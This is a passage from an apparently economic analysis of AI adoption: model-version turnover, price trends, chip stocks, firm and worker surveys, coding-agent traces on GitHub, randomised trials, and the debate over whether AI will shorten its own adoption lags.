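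A fall in an old model's share of firms can overstate how many firms switched. If 100 firms use the old model and 25 new customers choose the new one, the old model's share falls from 100% to 80% even though no firm has left it. The fall on Azure was steep enough to suggest that many firms did switch, but the published shares do not separate them from new customers.

In any month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues think these firms used their other models mainly to experiment. A firm testing a possible replacement would produce this pattern, because it would use the new model a little before moving much of its work. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses OpenRouter data and again finds frequent turnover among the leaders.

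Aubakirova and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and reached a similar conclusion about open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Several went from release to large-scale use within weeks and kept their gains after the initial curiosity faded. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter, and two work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in it. Both companies benefit if customers believe that switching models is easy and worthwhile. Still, the study found groups of early users who stayed with a model much longer than later arrivals did, which suggests that customers stop looking once a model suits their work.

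Older versions appear to stay in use longer on AI Ping, a service that sends requests to open-weight models hosted by many companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of its traffic from the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which date from around the start of that year, still received 32% of requests among the 16 model families shown, a larger share than the newer V3.2. Customers were also still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, although the company had released successors to it.

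The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut it down everywhere, because any company with suitable chips can keep hosting it. In AI Ping's records, 23 companies offered DeepSeek V3 or R1. Old versions of open-weight models can therefore stay in use longer than old GPT or Claude models. Li and colleagues caution that their figures are a snapshot and do not measure how quickly customers replace old versions.

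High turnover on OpenRouter is consistent with old versions staying in use on AI Ping. As total use grows, an old version falls in a ranking by market share even if none of its customers leave.

### Why customers keep a pinned version

Changing the model version named in a program takes a minute, but checking the result can take much longer. Li and colleagues suggest that a company sticks with an old version because it has already adjusted its instructions to it, tested the output and brought the cost under control. A better model can break the software around it. For example, a program that expects a date in one format may fail if the new model writes it in another, even if the date is correct.

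OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. Sometimes customers must also rewrite code. For example, several of Anthropic's newer models reject settings that older ones accepted, including "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. Customers who have paid to train a specialised version of an OpenAI model face a further cost, because OpenAI shuts down that version along with the model it is based on.

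Frequent releases give customers a reason to skip some of them. Suppose a provider releases a better version at the start of months 1, 5 and 9, and each saves a company $2,000 a month more than the one before. Testing each version costs $20,000.

| Versions the company adopts | Savings over the year | Cost of testing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| First only | $24,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
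| Second only | $32,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Third only | $24,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $48,000 | $60,000 | −$12,000 |

The company does best by skipping the first and third versions, although both are better than what it has. Similarly, the firm in David and Olsen's model delays buying a machine because a cheaper one is coming. If testing cost $2,000, adopting every version would be worthwhile.

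Users who would otherwise stay on an old model have to switch when the provider shuts it down, which happens at least once every year or two. Suppose a new version cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $70. Half of all use moves to it in the first month, and a tenth of the remainder moves each month after that. When the provider shuts down the old version at the end of month 12, 16% of use is still on it. The average cost of the task falls by $15 in the first month, by about $10 over the next eleven, and by almost $5 on the day of the shutdown.

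Some customers can keep using a model after OpenAI's shutdown date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want this, and cloud companies can set later dates of their own.

### The price of a fixed capability and the price paid

AI prices seem to fall very fast or hardly at all, depending on the measure. To track the price of a fixed capability, researchers choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. This measures best practice. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that cost $1 would cost about 8 cents a year later.

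The average price that customers actually pay has been much flatter.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score (Epoch AI) | Estimate of September 2026 | About 13-fold fall a year |
| Cheapest model in the class of GPT-4 (Demirer and colleagues) | About two years | 1,000-fold fall, or about 32-fold a year |
| Average price paid on OpenRouter, per million tokens read (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | Close to $1 throughout |
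| Average price paid on OpenRouter, per million tokens written (Demirer and colleagues) | 2025 | Between about $2 and $4, with no clear trend |

Estimates of the rapid price falls vary widely with the benchmark and the period. An earlier study by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmark prices, cites estimates of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold for two mathematics tests. The exact rate is uncertain, but all of these falls are much faster than the 10% a year for solar modules.

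Developers rarely cut the price of an existing closed model, meaning one whose files they keep private. In a typical week of 2025, models that changed price accounted for less than 1% of closed-model use on OpenRouter. A new version often did better work at its predecessor's price, so customers who had set their software to keep using the old version missed the improvement.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the flat average price to customers choosing better models as prices fell. Suppose everyone pays $1 for a task. Two new models then come out on the same day, one that does the same work for 8 cents and one that does better work for $1. If nine-tenths of customers choose the better model and one-tenth the cheaper, the average price becomes 91 cents. If they split evenly, it becomes 54 cents. In both cases everyone switches that day, so a slow fall in the average price paid is not evidence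 of slow adoption.

The average price did fall in 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. American businesses on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by early September. At that rate, the price would fall nearly threefold in a year, still far short of 13-fold. March was also a peak, so measuring from it makes the trend look steeper than it was.

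The average price fell because developers cut prices, including an 80% cut to OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model, and customers moved to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and some employers had started to make a mid-priced model the default for their staff. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* likewise found that prices were falling fastest for basic and mid-priced models, while prices for the most capable ones were steadier. A company that chooses a mid-priced model will stay behind best practice for as long as the better model costs more than it is worth to the company.

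A customer can pay less per token but more per finished task, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before it answers. OpenRouter's averages also leave out the discounts that providers give when a customer sends the same material repeatedly.

### Chips as an installed stock

Models do not wear out, but they need chips, which companies must buy, install and eventually scrap like other equipment. The stock of chips is unusually young. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year. If capacity rose from 1 to 4.6, chips installed during the year must supply at least 3.6 of the 4.6, or 78%.

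If capacity grew at a steady 4.6-fold a year, half of it would always be less than about five and a half months old. The same calculation gave four and a half years for American equipment in general. Waiting for old chips to wear out can therefore add little to the delay, because new chips soon make up most of the capacity.

The age of the world's stock of AI computing power depends somewhat on how the stock is measured. It roughly tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's measure, which includes memory and how fast chips can exchange data. Measured only by how much simple arithmetic the chips can do, it grew 2.6-fold, so at least 62% of it was less than a year old at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figure is higher because newer chips have improved more in memory and data exchange than in arithmetic.

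A new model usually doesn't need new chips, so for the chips' owner a better model is a disembodied improvement. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them. The chips can do that arithmetic for any set of weights, so the provider just replaces the old weights in memory with the new ones.

A new model has to fit in the memory of the provider's chips. Suppose it has 500 billion weights, each taking up one byte, or 500 gigabytes in total. To hold one copy, a provider would need at least seven older chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but only three newer ones with 192 gigabytes, plus more memory for customers' requests. The seven older chips also have to pass more data among themselves, which can make the model slower and more expensive to run. The provider can still use old chips for smaller models and keep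 the largest models on new ones.

A provider with no spare chips can't immediately move everyone to a new model that needs more computing per request. If the new model needs three times as much, the provider must triple its capacity, which takes between eight and nine months if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. If the number of requests is also tripling every year, most of the new chips go to serving the extra requests, and the move takes about two and a half years. If the new model instead needs only a third as much computing per request, the provider can move everyone at once and free two-thirds of its chips.

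In the meantime, providers can ration a model by limiting how many requests each customer sends, as Google did with its early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or by charging a high price so that customers use it only for difficult work. Providers seem to have faced shortages in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

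The price cuts of that summer are weak evidence for or against a shortage of computing capacity. They could be consistent with a shortage because the largest cut that Roytburg reports was to a small model. Small models generally need less computing per request, so a provider that moves customers from its largest model to a smaller one can serve more of them with the same chips. Price competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could also explain the cuts.

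Old models take up some of the chips that new ones need. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases, and it has also cited the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. A chip shortage can therefore slow a new model's spread while giving the provider a reason to shut down the old one sooner.

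## Surveys and trials of AI at work

Software developers who already use AI can move to a new model within weeks, but many other people and firms are still deciding whether to use AI at all. Estimates of the share of American firms using it in late 2025 range from 18% to 78%. Much of that range comes from how researchers worded their questions and whose answers they counted.

### The Census Bureau's question

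The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and has asked them about AI since September 2023. At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A builder who used ChatGPT only to write emails could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions" (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025).

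Far more firms said yes to the broader question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives growth figures that imply the share of firms reporting AI use under the old wording rose from 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. The later figures below come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the bureau's results.

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Firms using AI |
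|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 9.6% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 11 January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18.2% |
| 5 April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| 12 July 2026 | AI in any business function | 21.5% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

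The share rose by almost eight points when the wording changed and by less than one point over the following eight weeks, so the new wording must account for most of the jump. The wording mattered most in industries that use AI mainly in the office. According to Allen's figures, the share rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services.

The old wording also misled people about large firms. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart showing an apparent fall in AI use among firms with at least 250 employees, from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader wording, about 30% of these firms said yes by February 2026 and about 40% by October. A reader who saw only the first series would conclude that large firms were giving up on AI, while joining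 the two would make use appear to have more than tripled in a year.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after a presidential executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The share barely changed in the next two surveys, so the new name does not seem to have confused many firms.

Over the ten and a half months when the survey's wording stayed constant, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. If adoption follows a logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts, that rise implies that AI will take roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. If only half of firms ever adopt, going from 10% to 90% of that half would take roughly six and a half years. Less than a year of data is too little to show what share of firms will eventually adopt.

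Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared what firms expected with what they reported six months later, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

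### Counting firms, workers and payments

In its survey of AI use, the Census Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a longer version of the survey from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers.

The difference arises because large firms are rare, employ most people and use AI more. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms and 56% of employment. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of these firms used AI in spring 2026, as did 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. If 19% of firms with fewer than 100 employees used AI, the overall share would be 19% counting each firm equally and 30% weighting firms by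 employment.

Other researchers survey workers, including the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the Real-Time Population Survey. In November 2025, 41% of workers in that survey said they used generative AI for their jobs. Generative AI produces text, images or code, so the question leaves out older kinds of AI, such as factory inspection cameras.

The highest American estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which asked executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty and weighted their answers by employment. By this measure, 78% of people worked at firms that used some AI, and 54% at firms that used language models. Allen considers the survey a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI, because a company of 10,000 counts in full even if only one department uses it. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms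 use AI.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions, and 69% said their firms used AI. Their American data come from the Atlanta Fed's survey, so the study does not independently confirm the 78%.

Payments are another measure of adoption. Ramp, the business-spending company, counts a customer as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that, by this measure, more than half of all businesses were adopters in September 2026. But the records cover only Ramp's customers, who may be quicker than most to try new software. Payment records also miss people who use free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

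In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares Ramp's figure with one from the consulting firm McKinsey. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms using AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
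| Bonney and colleagues | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms using language models, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms using any AI, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
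| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries using any AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |
| Ramp | Ramp's customers that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |

Drawing a diffusion curve through several of these numbers would be a mistake, even though none is simply wrong. For example, putting the Census Bureau's 18% for late 2025 next to McKinsey's figure for mid-2026 would wrongly suggest that AI spread through the economy in six months.

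### How much of the work

A firm can count as an adopter and still do nearly all its work as before. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the questionnaire. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy at 45% and information technology at 41%.

Employees at 23% of firms had used AI for work tasks such as writing or looking up information, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some people therefore use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and some firms have adopted AI that their employees do not use for such tasks. Among firms whose employees did use it, 65% reported three or fewer kinds of task.

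Daily use is also low, though rising. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. The polling company Gallup found that 8% of American workers used AI daily in mid-2025. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 16% used AI daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year.

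The effect on the whole economy depends on three quantities:

gain in output per hour = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it × gain while they use it.

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (Yotzov et al., NBER, 2026) reports that about 3,000 American employees used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, only 4.5% of a 40-hour week.

One of the best-known estimates of the productivity gain per hour of AI use comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), who followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) reports that the agents' average productivity rose by 15%. The assistant was part of the software they worked in, so this is roughly a gain per hour of use.

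| Step | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI in a given week | 35.2% | 35.2% of workers |
| Share of their hours spent using it | 4.5% | 1.6% of all hours |
| Gain while using it | 15% | 0.24% more output per hour |

If the average of 1.8 hours already includes employees who never use AI, the first step is unnecessary and the result is about 0.7%. Either way, the gain is less than 1%, even though 78% of Americans work at firms that use AI. The calculation assumes that other workers gain as much as customer-support agents, which may not be true. A gain of 30% would double the result.

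Time saved on a task also does not always increase output. Imas describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Engineers finished tasks 8.7% faster, but their firms did not produce more on average. Output rose only at firms whose main product was software. A bank's engineers, for example, may finish an internal system sooner without the bank gaining customers.

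The multiplication also shows that AI's effect could keep growing after adoption rates level off. If everyone who already uses AI used it for twice as many hours, the effect would double, but the Census Bureau's headline figure would not change. Much of the lag weight may therefore fall in later years, when the diffusion curve for firms is nearly flat.

### What executives report

Executives' estimates are also small. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% said AI had not changed sales per employee at their firms over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. The average estimated productivity gain was 0.29%. If all of that gain came from the other 11% of firms, those firms gained about 2.6% on average, so a few firms may have made useful gains despite the small overall average.

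The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain so far. American executives expected 2.3%, and American employees 0.9%. The executives' expectations are a guide to what firms plan, but employees may know better which tasks take up their time.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives around the end of 2025. They asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and used the answers to calculate the implied change in revenue per employee. In an earlier version of the paper, the average answer to the direct question was 1.8% for 2025. The implied gain was about 0.6%.

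Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects delay, because better products and faster decisions take time to bring in revenue. That would fit the long lags before computers and electric motors raised measured productivity. Executives might instead be overestimating what AI does for their staff. People can badly misjudge even their own work. In an early 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers thought an AI tool had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is better evidence about perception than about current AI.

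The answer options add to the uncertainty. Executives chose ranges such as "1 to 5%", and Baslandze and colleagues counted each answer as the midpoint, here 3%. If 60% of executives chose that range and the rest reported no change, the calculated average would be 1.8%, but the true average would be 0.6% if each of those firms had gained 1%. The questions on revenue and employment used the same ranges, so the gain implied by those answers is also imprecise.

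Firms had not spent much on AI. The median firm with at least 500 employees planned to spend $300,000 on it in 2026, and median spending per employee among these firms was $258. Smaller firms planned a median of $357 per employee. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training rather than equipment. Firms spending this little have probably not reorganised much of their work around AI, though their staff may have spent time on new procedures that does not appear in the AI budget.

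More than 40% of firms had not invested in AI at all in 2025. Of these, 42% said the technology was not mature enough, which was the most common reason, and 36% said their staff were not trained to use it. The first group may be waiting for a better version, like the firms in David and Olsen's model. The second group needs a complementary investment in training, and better AI would not remove that need unless it were also easier to use.

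In the Census data, Bonney and colleagues found that firms performed better the more broadly they had integrated AI into their work. This could be because AI helps or because well-run firms find more uses for it. Only 2% of adopters said AI had reduced their employment. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, nearly nine in ten companies used AI, but 37% reported any effect on operating profit, no higher than the share the year before.

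### Coding agents on GitHub

Researchers can sometimes count traces of AI use without surveying anyone. For example, many coding agents, which are programs that carry out whole programming tasks such as finding and fixing a bug, sign the changes they make. Developers also often store instructions for these agents in files with standard names, such as CLAUDE.md.

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. About 12% of projects had agent files, and a further 11.5% contained changes that agents had made or helped make. Allowing for uncertainty in the method, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

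Hardly any of the projects used agents in 2024. Use began to grow rapidly in March 2025, shortly after Anthropic first released its agent Claude Code. If 1% of the projects used agents at the start of 2025, and the share followed a logistic curve that reached 22% by February 2026, it would go from 10% to 90% in about a year and a half. The Census figures imply that the same rise would take almost nine years among firms in general.

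The comparison favors coding agents, because a single file or signed change is enough to count a project as an adopter. The sample also includes only fairly popular, recently active projects and leaves out private company code. But the count misses some users, because developers can turn off an agent's signature. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 examples of each kind of trace by hand and found very few clear mistakes.

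Agents also spread quickly on GitHub because a developer there can often start using one without asking anybody. Adoption is slower inside companies. In Chen and Stratton's data, only about half of engineers had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firms bought licences. A survey that counted firms instead of engineers would have shown complete adoption from the day of purchase.

### AI-written text

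Written text carries fainter traces. Language models overuse certain words, so researchers can estimate how much text in a large collection came from AI without knowing which documents did. In Liang (2026), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, the method treats the collection as a mixture. If a word appears in a fraction *P* of human sentences and *Q* of AI sentences, it should appear in the collection at the rate

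(1 − *α*)*P* + *αQ*,

where *α* is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed.

Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it now appears in three of every 1,000 sentences, *α*, the estimated share of AI sentences, is 10%. Liang combined many words in this way and tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text. The estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points for reviews at machine-learning conferences and less than 3.3 for press releases.

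The same technology spread at very different speeds among people who do similar work. Reviewers for machine-learning conferences used much more AI-like language soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In reviews for one conference in 2024, the word "meticulous" was almost 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. Reviewers for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant change over the period Liang studied. Both groups could use ChatGPT from the same day, so the difference must come from the reviewers or the journals' rules.

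AI-assisted text spread through company press releases within months. Medical researchers seem to have been slower to write with AI. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted em dashes, which language models are known for using, in 69,632 papers posted on medRxiv before peer review.

| Year | Papers with a long dash in the discussion section |
|---|---|
| 2020 to November 2022 | 4.2% |
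| 2023 | about 4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |
| January to April 2026 | 20.9% |

The share did not change for about a year after ChatGPT's release and then rose fivefold in two years. Czuma found that long dashes were not already becoming more fashionable before ChatGPT. They also hardly increased in routine sections such as the acknowledgements, which rules out a change in how the website converts documents as the cause.

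Some of the delay may come from the time it takes to write a paper rather than from hesitation. Papers can take months to write, so one posted in early 2023 may have been nearly finished when ChatGPT came out. Newer models may also use long dashes more than the first version did, which would raise the count even if the number of users did not grow. The levelling off in 2026 is also ambiguous, because authors who know that long dashes look suspicious can delete them. Such traces date the spread of AI only roughly, and they don't measure whether anyone worked faster.

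### Access and use in trials

Randomised trials are better at measuring that. Researchers give a tool to people chosen at random and compare them with people who did not get it, so neither group's opinion of the tool affects the result. What such a trial measures directly is the effect of access:

effect of access = share of people who use the tool × effect on those who use it.

If 40% of employees with access to an assistant use it and save two hours a week each, access saves an average of 0.8 hours per employee per week. If only 5% use it, the average falls to 0.1 hours, even though each user still saves two hours.

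In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low report on a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students practised on the learning website Khan Academy with an AI tutor available. The students made small gains, about as large as those from Khan Academy without the tutor. They seldom used the tutor, however, so the trial provides little evidence of how much they would have learned from it. It does show that easy access to a tutor is not enough to get students to use it.

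People who use AI may choose the wrong tasks. Imas describes a trial by Otis and colleagues, who gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser but did not tell them what to ask it. In the trial of 640 owners, the adviser produced no gain on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well earned over 15% more with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked harder and vaguer questions. In most trials with large gains, the researchers or the employer chose the task and showed people how to use the tool. Those results are closer to what AI could do in a well-prepared workplace than to what it does when a company simply buys licences.

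According to Imas, Microsoft's sales staff were enthusiastic when they first got the company's AI assistant, Copilot, but daily use soon collapsed because they had no protected time to learn it. Use recovered only after managers changed how they introduced Copilot. The order of events fits a delay in complementary investment, but this was not a trial, so other causes are possible.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a six-month randomised trial of a generative AI assistant among office workers at many large firms. The assistant was built into the software they already used for email, documents and meetings. Workers with access spent less time on email and seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but they did not spend significantly less time in meetings.

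The likely reason is that a worker can change how she handles email on her own, but she can't shorten a meeting without the other people in it. Suppose eight people meet for an hour every week to share progress, and an assistant could summarise everybody's progress instead. If only four of them have the assistant, those four still have to attend because the others need to hear from them, so the team can't drop the meeting until all eight change how they work.

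A trial that gives an AI tool to half of a firm's staff for six months cannot measure the gains from reorganising work around the tool. The firm keeps its teams, job descriptions and meetings much as they were, partly because half its staff still have to work without the tool. Similarly, factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept their shafts and belts made early savings that were a poor guide to what a new layout would bring. To measure the gains from reorganising around AI, researchers would have to assign whole teams or whole firms to reorganise and follow them for years.

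## Whether AI will shorten its own adoption lags

These surveys and trials mostly concern AI that helps a person do an existing job. Some researchers expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity and computers did. Others expect it to spread much faster, because an AI that can do a whole job could also do much of the work of adopting it.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for long lags in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). They distinguish between invention, application and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is application, and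 getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. An AI company can speed up invention by itself, but application and diffusion depend on other people.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that each stage has its own speed limit. Developers have to learn from real use, which helps explain why self-driving cars took decades. A company that isn't yet allowed to put its cars on the road can't find out what goes wrong there, so slow adoption also slows improvement. Users then need time to learn, and organisations, laws and norms need time to change. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

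Their argument depends on which step of a job takes the most time, not on AI progress slowing down. They observe that earlier software has often sped up the same steps that AI speeds up now, while regulation and other outside constraints slow the rest. Suppose a building permit takes 10 days of drawing and 90 days of waiting for approval. If AI cuts the drawing to one day, the permit still takes 91 days.

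*AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) describes similar obstacles inside companies. After a successful pilot, a company still has to connect the AI to old computer systems, meet security and data rules, redesign its approvals, and decide who handles the cases the AI gets wrong. This work initially uses up part of the gain, but Nomura and Tatsumi expect it to become cheaper as companies reuse what they have learned. Koji Nomura is at Keio University in Tokyo, and Naoki Tatsumi works for Accenture, a consultancy that earns money from this kind of work. Their two-page note is a useful list of tasks, but it contains no data, so it is not evidence of how long the tasks take.

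### The case for a faster transition

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". A company would give it an account, and it would read the files, message its colleagues and take on projects like a new employee. Companies already know how to hire people and delegate to them, so they would have to change less to use one than to adopt a new tool. He thought such workers might arrive before companies had finished integrating weaker models, in which case much of the economic effect could come suddenly.

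A capable AI could also do much of the integration, such as writing the software that connects old systems, testing a new model on a company's typical requests and drafting new procedures. Every improvement in AI would then make the complementary investment cheaper. Better electric motors did not have this effect, because they did not help factory owners plan new buildings.

New firms can design their work around AI from the start, with nothing to convert, and take customers from older competitors, as minimills did in steel. The youngest firms gained from industrial AI while older ones lost. Minimills took decades to take over the market for steel bar, partly because companies had to build each plant, whereas a new design or software firm needs little equipment.

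Spending on AI has grown quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The first figures for 2026 implied 8-fold annual growth. Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. OpenAI's growth may since have stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), although the company says it is growing rapidly. Revenue combines spending by new customers with heavier use by existing ones, so it doesn't measure how many firms have adopted AI.

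### How each side replies

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", because access to a model is a poor guide to how people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users turned to one on any given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

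Later experience with thinking models supports the other side. GPT-5 automatically chose a thinking model when a question seemed to need one, and use of these models rose dramatically. This one product change removed a delay that had looked like users' reluctance, because users did not have to change anything themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the drop-in worker argument. They argue that the most important limits on adoption are outside the AI, so a better AI cannot remove them. An AI might draft a new approval procedure in a minute, but the managers who would lose authority still have to accept it. A new firm avoids that problem, but it still needs licences and customers who trust it. Greater output may also do little good in some fields. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many documents, the court has more to read and neither client is better off.

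Advocates of short lags can answer that much office work, such as programming or graphic design, needs no licence or change in the law. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the economy depends on steps that AI cannot do or people will not let it do. That share is probably much larger in medicine than in web design, so a single figure for AI's adoption lag would mean little even if economists could measure it.

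Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to build better AI without much human help (recursive self-improvement).

### Slow users or weak models

AI's small effect on productivity so far fits two opposite explanations. The models of 2025 may have been able to do a great deal that people and firms were slow to use them for, or users may already have obtained most of what those models could offer. The made-up figures below start from the 0.24% gain in output per hour that surveys of AI use suggest.

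| | Slow users | Weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if everyone made full use of 2025's models | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Share of that gain achieved so far | 10% | 100% |
| Gain so far | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Further gain still to come from the same models | 2.16 points | none |

An economist cannot tell the two cases apart from the productivity gain so far. The clean test would be to stop improving the models and see whether productivity kept rising, but nobody will run it because developers release better models every few months and shut down the old ones within a year or two.

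The Remote Labor Index measures what AI models can do, whether or not anyone has adopted them. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. Human judges compare each model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share they judge at least as good.

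| Date | Best published result |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| November 2026 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The first two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In October 2025, a client who gave such a project to the best AI agent would have received acceptable work about once in 40 attempts, so clients who kept hiring freelancers were not slow to adopt. Weak models are enough to explain why AI had replaced few whole jobs by then, but not why many office workers rarely used it for email and drafts, which it already did well.

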